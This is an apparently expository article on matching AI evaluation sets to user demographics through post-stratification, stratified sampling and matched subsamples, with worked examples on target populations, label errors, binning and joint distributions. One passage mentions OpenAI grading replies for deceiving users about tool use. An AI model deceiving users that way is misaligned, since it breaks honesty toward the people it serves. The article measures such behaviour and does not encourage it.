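# Matching AI evaluation sets to user demographics by post-stratified subsampling, and where the matching fails

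## What it means for an evaluation set to represent users

An evaluation set is a collection of inputs that developers use to test an AI system. Experts write many of these sets from scratch. Others come from deployment logs, which record what people asked a working system. Developers can seldom test on a whole log, because running the system costs money and grading its answers often costs more, so they pick a subset. One way to do this is demographic matching, which means choosing or weighting cases so that the subset has the same mix of age, sex and similar traits as the system's users. The method comes from survey research, where statisticians have used it for decades.

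Some developers of health assistants already recommend a form of matching evaluation sets to users. Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a Fitbit assistant that Google released to over 13,000 consenting users. They advise developers to check that evaluation datasets represent "the population of interest" and to adjust them, for instance by oversampling. Turning that advice into a procedure takes several decisions. Published evaluations use parts of the procedure, but none appears to use all of it.

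### From a log to a score

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes testing a new model on a log of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random and delete everything after each drawn message, leaving a conversation prefix. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for a particular misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. If 12 in 100,000 replies show the misbehaviour, the forecast rate for the released model is also 12 in 100,000.

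In making that forecast, the developer treats the 12 replies, which describe only the sampled prefixes, as an estimate for everyone. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, explain what justifies this. They treat the evaluation data as a finite population of N units, each with a grade, whether or not anyone has measured it. The target is the average of all N grades. The average over a sample is a sound estimate of that target if the sample is a probability sample, meaning that every unit had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the chances differ, the evaluator divides each grade by its unit's chance before averaging, and the estimate is again right on average over repeated draws. Whether the estimate is sound depends on how the evaluator chose the units, not on whether they look typical.

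*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two things an evaluation average can describe: performance on the fixed set of items, and performance on a wider population that the items represent. The first is the right target for comparing two models on the same problems. A developer who reports a failure rate "for our users" means the second, and that population usually includes people whose conversations were never logged.

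### What a random sample already does

A simple random sample from a complete log of users matches the user population on average. Suppose the log covers all N users and the evaluator draws n of them at random, so that each has the same chance, n/N, of entering the set. A group that makes up 23% of the users then makes up 23% of the sample, on average over repeated draws. This is true of any group, whether it is women aged 45 to 54, people the developer cannot identify, such as those with undiagnosed diabetes or those who understate their drinking, or people with any combination of such traits. Matching such a sample on age and sex therefore corrects no bias.

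Demographic matching is therefore justified mainly when logs cover users unequally, as most do. Williams and colleagues include only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with file attachments, and they caution that their rates best describe the conversations that remain. Sampling randomly from those conversations does not correct for the exclusions.

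Cases can also drop out after a random draw. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 200 sessions uniformly from about 18,000 on a platform for scientific work. They kept only the 178 that ran to completion under all nine models, partly because some models refuse some requests on safety grounds. This rule is fair to the models, since all nine face the same tasks, but it excludes any request that even one model refused, so the scores don't cover those parts of scientists' use.

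Collecting more data does not fix unequal coverage, as Kawano and colleagues show on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which the users themselves rated every response. They sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the rest, then computed averages as if the sampling had been random. The correlation between being in the sample and the rating was only 0.029 at a sampling budget of 5%. But the error in the average persisted as the budget grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value. They add that such uneven selection is not unusual in deployed systems, where a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention often determines which conversations reach a human grader.

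### An invented example

In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a company runs a health assistant. Of its users, 60% are aged 18–44 and 40% are 45 and over. The company is allowed to test only on conversations from users who have consented, and younger users consent more readily. Its log covers 10,000 consenting users, of whom 8,000 (80%) are aged 18–44 and 2,000 (20%) are 45 and over. The company wants to know how often a new model's replies would fail across the whole user base, with each user counting once. A random sample of users from this log would be about 80% younger users, even though they make up only 60% of the user base.

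Real health data can be demographically lopsided. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They call this a convenience sample and say it is not demographically representative. India supplied 44.5% of the users, but only 36 of the Indian users were aged 36 or older. What people asked varied somewhat with age. In Brazil, symptom questions rose from 14.9% of health conversations among 18–25-year-olds to 21.6% among those aged 36 and over. If a model handles symptom questions worse than general ones, testing it on a log with too few older users will overstate its performance.

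### Post-stratification

Survey statisticians have long dealt with samples whose make-up differs from the population's, and post-stratification is one of their standard remedies. Its purpose, in the words of Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, is "to correct for known differences between sample and population." The statistician divides the population into cells, each a combination of traits such as women aged 45 to 54, and looks up each cell's share of the population in a census or a similar source. The estimate for the whole population is then

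estimate = P₁m₁ + P₂m₂ + … + P_J m_J

where P_j is the share of cell j in the target population and m_j is the average result among the sampled cases in that cell. For the health assistant, with age as the only trait, this comes to 0.6 times the failure rate among younger users plus 0.4 times the rate among older ones. A plain average over the log would use 0.8 and 0.2.

In this formula, the sample's own cell sizes no longer affect how much each cell counts, though they still affect how precisely the evaluator knows each m_j. Little (1993), in *Post-Stratification*, writes the same sum case by case, giving each case a weight equal to its cell's population share divided by its cell's share of the sample. A person's weight therefore depends on who else is in the sample. Gelman describes seven CBS polls from the week before the 1988 US presidential election. All seven had the same design and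 target population, yet the weight on men relative to women ranged from 1.10 to 1.27, because each poll happened to reach a different ratio of men to women.

Statisticians use post-stratification to reduce variance and to reduce bias from poor frame coverage (Valliant, 1993, *Post Stratification and Conditional Variance Estimation*). The frame is the list or device through which a survey finds its respondents. In an AI evaluation, the log serves as the frame, so the 80/20 split in the invented example is a coverage problem.

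The formula treats the sampled cases in each cell as a simple random sample of everyone in that cell, an assumption Gelman calls its implicit model. For the health assistant, the 2,000 consenting older users would have to resemble a random draw from all older users. If those who consent differ from those who refuse in some omitted covariate that affects the replies, the resulting error stays in the estimate.

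Agreement on the chosen traits isn't evidence that the assumption holds either, since the weights force it. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) applies the technique to a large collection of synthetic personas divided into 204 cells. Afterwards, the distance between the collection and its reference population on the three traits that define the cells is zero "by construction", and it would be zero however unusual the personas were in other respects.

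### Stratify, weight or discard

People often run together three procedures that use the same cells and the same target shares: stratified sampling, post-stratification and the matched subsample.

In stratified sampling, the evaluator fixes the cells first and draws from each one separately. For the health assistant, that could mean drawing 600 users at random from the younger group and 400 from the older one. The evaluator must know every user's cell before the draw. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, points out that a general population survey in the United States cannot meet this requirement for race, education or income, because no list of the whole population records them. A company that stores its users' ages can stratify them by age.

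AI developers have begun to sample this way, though seldom by demographics. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose it as a routine step in testing AI products. A domain expert names the features likely to affect the system, such as transaction type, region or user profile, and their real proportions come from historical data or business knowledge. If each group gets only its real proportion, a group with 2% of the users supplies 20 cases in 1,000, which is too few to judge how well the system works for that group. In that case, the paper's claim that the method ensures adequate representation of small but critical subgroups is too strong.

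*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) filtered 34,919 real conversations from a companion chatbot, removing acute-crisis scenarios among others, and later drew 999 segments by stratum from a population of about 18,400. Each stratum had a sampling rate and a weight, and the weights are needed whenever the sampling rates differ. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day over six months to represent overall use. Each day was in effect a stratum, and a conversation on a busy day was less likely to be selected than one on a quiet day. An unweighted average would therefore give each day about the same weight, regardless of how many conversations took place that day.

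In post-stratification, the evaluator draws the cases first, then sorts them into cells, keeps all of them and changes only their weights. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting biased samples, traces the technique to stratified sampling and explains that the adjustment comes after the draw because it deals with errors that arise outside the sampling design, such as people not responding. Kolenikov complains that most people who say "post-stratified" have matched each trait separately, without knowing the population count for every combination. True post-stratification on age, sex and education needs the full three-way table of those counts.

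A matched subsample is made by discarding some of the existing cases. The health company would remove cases from users under 45 at random until they made up 60% of its evaluation set. Anyone who later uses the set can take a plain average, without the risk of forgetting or misapplying weights. The drawback is that each discarded case carried some information about younger users. If nobody has graded those cases yet, less is lost, and the procedure amounts to a stratified draw from the log in the target proportions. If they have already been graded, discarding them wastes grading work that weighting would have used.

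All three procedures estimate the same quantity, which is the sum over cells of each cell's target share times its average. Gelman treats classical stratified sampling as a special case of post-stratification. So when the log is lopsided, all three depend on the same assumption about the people inside each cell, and none removes a bias that the others leave.

Some demographic adjustments are none of the three. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of a conversational agent for assessing symptoms, found that recruiting through the Fitbit app had skewed its study population. It added an auxiliary study of 1,509 people from a general panel and selected 445 cases from it, favouring the age and sex groups that were scarcest in the main study. This gives clinicians more cases from those groups to examine, but it does not make the selection's age and sex shares match those of any population, so a plain average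 over the 445 cases would not estimate any population's rate.

### Chance variation

Matching is also useful when the log is complete, because a random sample has the right make-up on average but any single draw can miss. In a random sample of 1,000 from a population in which 40% are 45 or over, the older share will fall between about 37% and 43% in 19 draws out of 20. Fixing the shares in advance removes this variation. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) used a similar method on collections of human writing, drawing 1,000 random subsets and keeping the one whose distribution on six linguistic dimensions was closest to that of the full collection.

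Stratifying improves precision more when the cells' average grades differ more. Under simple random sampling, the expected squared error of the overall average is proportional to the variance of the grades across all cases. Stratified sampling with proportional shares removes the differences between cells from that error, leaving it proportional to the average variance within them. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues report in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that the stratified error is equal or lower. In their tests on image classifiers, stratifying made no difference on one dataset, but it cut the labels needed about fivefold on a second and about tenfold on a third.

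Those gains came from cells built from predictions of where the model would go wrong. Stratifying by age and sex will rarely help as much. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time in one half of a population and 20% in the other, a large gap by most standards. The variance across all cases is 0.1275, and the average variance within the halves is 0.125. Stratifying by these two halves therefore lowers the squared error by 2%, about as much as drawing 1,020 users instead of 1,000.

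## Choosing the population and measuring its demographics

The target shares in the post-stratification formula come from outside the sample, so an evaluator has to decide which population to take them from. "Our users" could mean everyone with an account, everyone active in the past month, or the people who will use the next version. The evaluator also has to decide whether to include people whose conversations the developer has no permission to test on, and then choose what to count.

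### Users, conversations and turns

Suppose the invented health assistant has 100 active users in a month, 60 under 45 and 40 aged 45 or over. Ninety-six are light users, who have two conversations each, with three turns per conversation. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. The other four, all in the older group, are heavy users, who have 27 conversations each, with eight turns per conversation. Replies fail 5% of the time for light users and 10% of the time for heavy users, who ask harder questions. The month's total is 300 conversations and 1,440 turns.

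| What the evaluator counts | Share from users 45 and over | Share from the four heavy users | Failure rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40% | 4% | 5.2% | How often do replies fail for the average user? |
| Conversations | 60% | 36% | 6.8% | How often do replies fail in the average conversation? |
| Turns | 75% | 60% | 8.0% | What share of all replies fail? |

All three failure rates are correct. The rate by user suits a claim about people, such as that the assistant works as well for older users as for younger ones. The rate by turn suits a forecast of how many bad replies the system will produce. OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by turn, since its researchers draw messages uniformly from the log. The share of users who meet at least one failure in the month is a separate quantity, about 29% here if failures are independent of one another.

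Weighting by age does not turn one of these rates into another. Suppose the company draws turns at random and then weights them so that older users count for 40%, their share of users. Four heavy users still produce 80% of the turns in the older group, so that group's failure rate is 9%. The estimate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 9% = 6.6%, but the rate for the average user is 5.2%. The weighted sample has the right age mix but still overrepresents heavy users within the older group. To estimate the rate by user, the company should draw users first and then one turn from each, or divide each turn's weight by the number of turns its user contributed.

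Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) made this choice explicitly in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 826 accounts on the social network X, each controlled by a language model playing a fixed character, and recorded what X showed them. Some accounts lasted three days or less and others more than three weeks. To measure how much toxic or political content the feeds carried, the researchers averaged the daily rates within each account, then averaged across accounts, so every account counted equally.

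### Census targets and user targets

For most AI systems, a census describes the wrong people, though it is the easiest place to find demographic shares. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults from the online panel Prolific who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and wanted to correct for the panel's make-up. Zou decided against weighting the respondents to match all adults, as surveys of technology use routinely do, because AI use rises steeply with education and falls with age. This weighting would push the sample towards the profile of people who don't use AI.

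No census of AI users exists, so Zou constructed the figures. For each combination of age band a and education band e,

users(a, e) = N(a, e) × r(a, e)

where N is the number of adults in that combination, from the Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey, and r is the share of them who use AI assistants. The Pew Research Center publishes adoption rates by age and by education but not for the combinations. Zou therefore adjusted a grid of rates repeatedly until it reproduced both sets of Pew figures. Summing the users in each band gives the target shares for age and for education. Zou then raked the survey to those shares, meaning that she adjusted the respondents' weights repeatedly until each trait's separate distribution matched its target.

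Many different grids would reproduce the same Pew figures. The separate shares for age and education would not change, because they follow directly from the population counts and Pew's rates. But the shares for combinations, such as graduates over 65, depend on how the grid was filled in, which matters to an evaluator who wants to match them. Zou was cautious about a similar step, keeping her targets for income and employment out of the main results because calculating them meant assuming that people of the same age and education adopt AI at the same rate whatever their income or job.

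The choice of target made more difference than the details of the weighting. With AI-user targets for age and education, ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of respondents and Gemini of 25%. With census targets, the figures were 52% and 31%. Across four headline results, census-weighted estimates differed from the AI-user-weighted ones by 3.6 percentage points on average, while unweighted estimates differed by only 0.6. If the AI-user targets are right, weighting to the census made the estimates considerably less accurate than leaving the sample unweighted.

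Census weights also made the survey less precise. Zou reports an effective sample size (the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision) of about 1,800 with the AI-user weights and about 620 with the census weights. Precision fell because people aged 65 and over make up more than a fifth of US adults but only 72 of the 1,999 respondents, so each of them would have to count as about six respondents.

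A general-population target makes sense when the general population will use the system, such as when a government plans to offer an assistant to every adult. Even then, weighting current users to match the census assumes, for example, that older people who don't use AI would ask for the same things as older people who do.

The users of AI assistants in general are also a poor target for any one assistant. In Zou's survey, the average age was 33 among people whose main assistant was Claude, 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. Users of fitness trackers vary in a similar way. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) built an AI health coach that uses tracker data, and women made up 70.5%, 49.2% and 59.4% of the three large cohorts of tracker users they worked with. A developer who took the demographics of tracker users from a published study could get any of these figures, so the developer's own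 count of its users is a better source where it has one.

Outsiders seldom have such a count. Morosini and colleagues wanted the ages of their invented characters to resemble those of X's users, and estimated the age mix by multiplying each age group's share of the US population by the share of that group on the platform. They then rescaled the products to add up to 100%. Redoing the sum from their printed inputs gives slightly different weights:

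| Age | Census share | Usage rate | Product | Recomputed weight | Printed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 13.3% | 84% | 11.17% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| 30–49 | 25.8% | 81% | 20.90% | 39.0% | 38.9% |
| 50–64 | 19.0% | 73% | 13.87% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| 65 and over | 17.1% | 45% | 7.70% | 14.3% | 14.4% |

The differences of a tenth of a point don't matter, and rounding in the inputs would explain them. The usage rates are more worrying. The paper labels them as rates for Twitter (now X), which would mean that 73% of Americans aged 50 to 64 used it. That is implausibly high, and the figures look like Pew's 2021 rates for using any social media. If so, the weights describe social media users as a whole, who are older than Twitter users.

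Even with good weights, a sample of only 14 characters could have been unrepresentative. A weight of 14.4% implies about two characters aged 65 or over, but the draw produced none, which happens about 11% of the time with 14 independent draws. Fixing the number of characters in each age group beforehand would have prevented this.

### Proportional and equal allocation

An evaluator who has target shares and a total number of cases can divide the cases between groups in two common ways. Proportional allocation, which a matched subsample uses, makes each group's share of the sample equal to its share of the population. Equal allocation gives every group the same number of cases. This gives small groups enough cases to be examined separately, but an unweighted average then counts a member of a small group more heavily than a member of a large one.

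Lee and colleagues used equal allocation to test their health coach. They asked professional lifestyle coaches to compare two 12-week plans for the same person, one based on simulations of how the person's body would respond to new habits and the other based only on past data. From a cohort of 2,780 people, the researchers defined five groups by traits such as daily steps, sleep and weight, and drew ten people at random from each. One group, the "balanced maintainers", was moderately active and slept enough. The groups ranged from 2.81% to 12.73% of the cohort, so someone in the smallest group was about four and a half times as likely to enter the test as someone in the largest.

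That design suits testing whether the plans work for different kinds of people. Proportional allocation of the same 50 places would have put about sixteen people in the largest group and four in the smallest, too few to learn much about that group. With ten in each, the researchers could see that the coaches preferred the simulation-based plans in 80% of comparisons for people with several health risks, but in only 60% for active people who slept too little. The coaches' comments pointed the researchers to a likely reason for the lower figure, which was that some plans recommended more walking to people who already walked a great deal.

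The overall preference rate, 71.4%, is harder to interpret because the sample was split nearly equally among five groups of unequal size (the researchers dropped one person from the test because of a data error). Weighting each group's rate by its size gives about 70.4%. The two figures are close only because the largest group had the lowest rate and the second-largest had the highest, so their effects roughly cancel. Weighting would have reduced precision only slightly, since ten people from each group, weighted by group size, give an effective sample size of about 42 out of 50. An evaluator who wants both subgroup results and an overall average can therefore often sample the groups equally and weight the results afterwards.

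A larger problem with the overall figure, which weighting cannot fix, is that the five groups together contain only 38.8% of the cohort. The other 61.2% had no chance of selection, so the test gives no direct evidence about them, and neither 71.4% nor 70.4% is an estimate for the whole cohort. Lee and colleagues also had a language model compare the plans of 2,613 people from the cohort. That is better evidence about the cohort as a whole, but it relies on an automated judge instead of human ones.

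Developers often describe an evaluation set as diverse, meaning that it contains many kinds of people. To be representative, it must also contain them in the same proportions as the target population. For example, a set of 200 people with 50 in each of four age bands is as diverse as possible across those bands, but if the oldest band makes up 10% of users, its share of the set is 2.5 times too large.

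*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,084 multiple-choice questions based on the health records of 200 tracker users. The researchers chose these users from a larger cohort for "high coverage across taxonomies" and say that they span a diverse range of demographic characteristics, but set no target shares for them. They also excluded people from a question when their data gave no clear answer, which tilts the questions towards people with clear-cut records. Each person supplied about 20 questions on average, but the number could vary between people, so the demographic mix of the questions may differ from that of the users.

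None of this is a defect in a benchmark for ranking models, but it limits what the scores mean. The best model answered 72.9% of the questions correctly, and there is no reason to expect the same rate across tracker users in general. Computing answers from real measurements, which the paper says keeps the benchmark "faithful to the target population", makes the individual records realistic but doesn't affect whether the mix of people is right.

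### Where demographic labels come from

To match a log to a target population, the evaluator needs the population's demographic shares and the traits of each person in the log. These traits usually come from self-reports, account records, and the developer's inferences.

Asking people is the only practical way to learn some traits that few companies store, such as education. A survey of users gives the target shares, but the evaluator can label a logged conversation only if its author also answered the survey. Some people also skip questions. In the largest medical cohort that Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues used, 2.2% of 22,748 people are listed as "Other / Unknown / Not reported" for sex. That category combines people who gave an answer with people who gave none, so an evaluator could not match it to any census category.

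Much of the information in account records is self-reported, as survey answers are, even though the records look more reliable. X asks for a date of birth at registration but not for gender or location. Morosini and colleagues had their software enter a random birth date within each account's assigned age band. They chose display names to suggest a gender and routed each account's traffic through an internet address in its assigned state. An analyst working from X's records would have found 826 users with ages, probable genders and home states, all of them invented. Few real users do all this, but a VPN changes a user's apparent location in the same way, and a child who wants an adult account has a reason to give a false birth date.

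The audit also depended on X inferring gender from display names and location from IP addresses. The researchers could not confirm this from outside the company, but they note that advertisers commonly make such inferences.

Developers can also infer traits from behaviour, such as the topics people raise or the way they write, but the people mislabelled are likely to be those who behave unlike others in their group. If a 60-year-old asks for help with a university exam, the software may well label her young. The evaluator would then fill the "older" group with people whose questions fit the software's model of older people. The purpose of the inference also matters. A company that predicts which users are minors to protect them has good reason to treat doubtful cases as minors, but doing so inflates the share of minors in the data.

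Labeling errors can leave a sample mismatched even when it appears to match perfectly. In the earlier example, the health company's log has 10,000 users, of whom 8,000 are under 45 and 2,000 are 45 or over, but the target population is 40% older users. If the company doesn't know its users' ages and relies on software that correctly labels 90% of the younger users and 80% of the older ones, the software will label 2,400 users as older, 1,600 correctly and 800 wrongly. It will label the other 7,600 as younger, including 400 who are older.

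The company now draws a matched subsample of 1,000, taking 400 users at random from those labelled older and 600 from those labelled younger. The labels put the older share at 40%, but only about 267 of the first 400 and 32 of the other 600 are older, so the true share is about 30%. If replies fail 5% of the time for younger users and 15% for older ones, the true failure rate across the user base is 9%. The unmatched log would give 7% and the matched subsample gives about 8%, so matching on these labels removes only about half of the error.

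Using the same software to label the whole user base would not cancel the mistakes. The software would label 38% of the user base as older, and a subsample matched to that figure would have a true older share of about 29%, slightly worse than before. This happens because the "older" label is wrong more often in the log, where a third of the people labelled older are actually younger. In the user base, the figure is about 16%, because younger users are scarcer there.

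Measuring the software's error rates does help, for example by asking a random sample of the logged users for their ages. With the error rates above, the company could take 566 users labelled older and 434 labelled younger, and 40% of the sample would truly be older. The measured failure rate would also be accurate only if replies to mislabelled users fail as often as replies to the rest of their true age group, which is doubtful when the labels are inferred from behaviour.

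### What EU law asks of test data

Some developers will also have a legal duty to use representative test data. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for systems the Act classes as high-risk to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as far as possible free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

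Beyond demographics, Article 10 requires the data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, to the extent that its intended purpose makes this necessary. If a developer was selling a system to hospitals, an evaluation set with the right mix of ages and sexes could still fall short if every conversation came from office workers. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent, and look for biases and gaps. The article contains no numerical test of representativeness and no list of traits to match, so the provider has to choose a target population and defend the choice.

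These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The regulation did not change the data-governance duties for the Annex III uses. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. A consumer health assistant will come under Article 10 only if its intended purpose makes it high-risk.

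## Forming cells and drawing the matched sample

Once an evaluator has the target shares and knows each logged user's traits, drawing a matched subsample of n users takes five steps:

1. Divide each continuous covariate, such as age, into bins.
2. Cross the bins with the other covariates, so that every combination is a cell. Six age bands, two sexes and 17 provinces make 204 cells.
3. Multiply n by each cell's share of the target population to get the cell's target count.
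4. Round the target counts to whole numbers that still add up to n.
5. Draw that many users at random from each cell, without replacement.

In step 4, ordinary rounding can change the total. If three cells each hold a third of the population and n is 100, each target count of 33.3 rounds to 33, which leaves one place empty. The largest-remainder method rounds every target count down, then gives the leftover places to the cells that lost the largest fractions.

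In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used this method to draw 500 people from a Dutch survey panel, to test how well language models predict a particular person's survey answers. They crossed four age bands with gender and household type, and in one of their samples the 24 cells held 3,867 people. Rounding each cell's target down filled 487 places, and the other 13 went to the cells with the largest fractional parts. The cell for men aged 65 and over living with a partner but no children had a target of 52.495 and narrowly missed an extra place. On average, cell counts differed from their targets by about a quarter of a person.

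In step 5, however, Jia and colleagues ranked the people in each cell by how many survey answers they had given and took those at the top, rather than drawing at random. They did this because a model needs past answers to work from and the researchers need later answers to check it against. The resulting sample has the panel's mix of ages, genders and households, but it consists of the panel's most diligent respondents. If diligent people answer more predictably than others, the models will look better than they would on the whole panel. A health company would make the same mistake if it picked the users with the fullest records in each cell, who are likely to be its heaviest users.

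### What wide bins hide

Matching on age bands corrects each band's share of the sample but not the distribution of ages within the band. In the invented example, 2,000 of the 10,000 users (20%) in the health company's log are 45 or over, compared with 40% of the target population. Suppose that half of the target population's users aged 45 or over are at least 65, and that replies fail 5% of the time for users under 45, 10% for those aged 45–64 and 20% for those 65 and over. The true failure rate for the target population is then 9%.

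If willingness to consent keeps falling with age, the log's 2,000 older users might include only 400 people aged 65 or over. Replies to older users would then fail 12% of the time in the log, compared with 15% among all older users. A plain average over the log gives 6.4%. Matching on the two age bands gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 12% = 7.8%, which removes only about half of the error. Splitting the older band at 65 removes the rest.

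The split works perfectly here because the failure rate changes only at 45 and 65. If it rises gradually with age, any set of bins leaves some error, and in a simple case there is a formula for how much. Suppose that users' ages follow a bell curve, the log's users are slightly younger on average, and the failure rate rises in a straight line with age. After matching on bins, the log's users are still slightly too young within each bin, by an amount proportional to the variance of age in that bin. The fraction of the original error that remains is therefore the fraction of the total variance in age that lies within the bins. For bins holding equal numbers of people, this gives:

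| Number of bins | Error removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 96% |

Statisticians usually credit a 1968 paper by William Cochran for the rule of thumb that five bins are enough. Rubin and Rosenbaum (2012), in *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score*, describe one of its examples, a comparison of death rates among cigarette smokers, cigar and pipe smokers, and non-smokers within age classes. The figure quoted for five bins varies. Akers (2010), in *Determination of the Optimal Number of Strata for Bias Reduction*, quotes 95% and credits a 1965 article.

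Much of the later evidence comes from medical and social research that bins people by propensity score instead of by a single trait. This score is the estimated probability that a person with given traits belongs to one group rather than another, such as treated rather than untreated patients. In a deployment log, it could be the probability that a user consented to testing. *The performance of different propensity score methods for estimating marginal hazard ratios* states that using five equal-sized classes of this score removes about 90% of the bias from measured covariates when the effect is linear.

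Five bins are a reasonable start, but the 10% of the error that remains doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Chance variation does, so the remaining error can become the main one in a large sample. Akers simulated samples of 100 to 50,000 people with 3 to 20 bins, and found that more bins removed more bias, especially in the larger samples. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* recommends repeating the analysis with different numbers of bins to see whether the answer changes. An evaluator with a large log can do this easily, since it needs no new grading.

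If the failure rate jumps at a particular age, the evaluator should put a bin edge there, even if the resulting bins are unequal. The target data also limit which bins the evaluator can use. A company that knows only how many of its users are 45 or over cannot match on a split at 65, even if its log contains exact birth dates.

### Separate and joint distributions

An evaluator who matches the share of each age band and the share of each sex has not necessarily matched the combinations. The following table compares the health company's users with a sample that has the right shares of both traits:

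| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | Users 20%, sample 30% | Users 40%, sample 30% | Users 60%, sample 60% |
| 45 and over | Users 30%, sample 20% | Users 10%, sample 20% | Users 40%, sample 40% |
| All ages | Users 50%, sample 50% | Users 50%, sample 50% | |

The sample's age mix and sex mix each match the users' exactly, but it has a third fewer older women than it should and twice as many older men. If replies fail 20% of the time for older women and 5% for everyone else, the true failure rate is 9.5%, but the sample gives 8%.

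The error depends on older women being a special case. Suppose instead that being older adds ten points to anyone's failure rate and being a woman adds three points at any age. The overall rate then depends only on how many older people and how many women there are, so the sample gives the right answer. Matching each trait separately is therefore enough when the effects of the traits add up. Evaluators rarely know this in advance, and it is unlikely to hold for health questions because many conditions affect one sex at certain ages.

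An evaluator gets the sample in the table by multiplying the separate shares, so 40% older and 50% women gives 20% older women. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, which tested whether language models playing people described to them reproduce the results of published studies on security and privacy. The simulated participants had to resemble the real ones, so for several of these studies the researchers multiplied the separate sex, education and age shares to set the size of each cell, rounded by largest remainder, and drew matching people at random from US Census records.

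Multiplying assumes that the traits are independent, for instance that the same fraction of older and younger participants have a degree. This could distort some of the benchmark's tests, which compare security attitudes between age groups and between education groups. If the older participants in a real study had less schooling, part of the age difference came from schooling. The simulated sample would lack that part even if the model imitated every person perfectly.

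### How far from independence real populations are

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, by Song and Hong, measures how much the assumption of independence matters for the population of South Korea. It compares a million synthetic Korean personas that NVIDIA released in April 2026 with the official resident register for the same month, sorting both into 204 cells by sex, age group and province. The measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. A distance of 0.02 means that 2% of the people would have to change cells to make the distributions equal.

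| Distribution compared with the register | Distance |
|---|---|
| Separate official shares multiplied together | 0.0520 |
| NVIDIA's dataset | 0.0181 |
| NVIDIA's dataset after matching each separate distribution | 0.0073 |
| A random draw of a million people from the register, on average | 0.0051 |

Assuming independence would put 5.2% of Koreans in the wrong cell, even if all three separate distributions were known exactly. The error in NVIDIA's dataset is much smaller, but still about three and a half times what chance alone would produce.

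The distance of 0.0181 isn't quite comparable with the 0.0520 for independence, because it includes errors in the separate distributions, mainly age. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the dataset and 16.3% of the register. After Song and Hong adjusted the dataset to match each separate distribution, the distance fell to 0.0073, a seventh of the figure for independence. The dataset therefore reproduces most of the real association between sex, age and province.

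Part of the gap comes from the date of the target rather than from how NVIDIA built the dataset. The dataset's distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals is only 0.0056, about what a random draw would give. The register moved by 0.0160 between January 2025 and April 2026 as the population aged and relocated. An evaluator who reuses last year's target shares can expect a similar gap.

These results cover only three traits. NVIDIA says in its documentation that it assumed the traits in some other combinations were independent, because public data was limited. Song and Hong summarise an earlier audit by Bae, which examined such combinations and found that matching each trait's distribution separately did not guarantee a match on the joint distribution.

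### Sparse and empty cells

Matching on every combination of covariates gets the joint distribution right, but each added covariate multiplies the number of cells. Song and Hong had a million records, and none of their 204 cells was empty. The smallest held 246 records. Dividing age more finely left some cells empty even with that many records. With five-year age bands, one of 544 cells was empty, and with single years of age, 25 of 2,754 were.

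Most logs are much smaller. A log of 10,000 users with the same make-up would have two or three people in the smallest of the 204 cells, and adding education or language would leave many cells empty. Linzer (2011) writes that survey researchers typically have to stop at three or four categorical variables because the cells become sparse.

Exact matching is impossible when a cell with a positive target share is empty, because there is nobody to draw and no average to weight. A cell with only one or two people still gives an estimate, but a single unusual reply can change the result for the whole group.

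The simplest remedy for a sparse cell is to merge it with a similar one, such as men aged 75–84 with men aged 85 and over. The merged cell needs only a combined target share, but the evaluator then assumes that the people drawn from it represent both groups. Merging therefore works better when the system is likely to perform similarly on both groups than when the cells are merely adjacent in a table.

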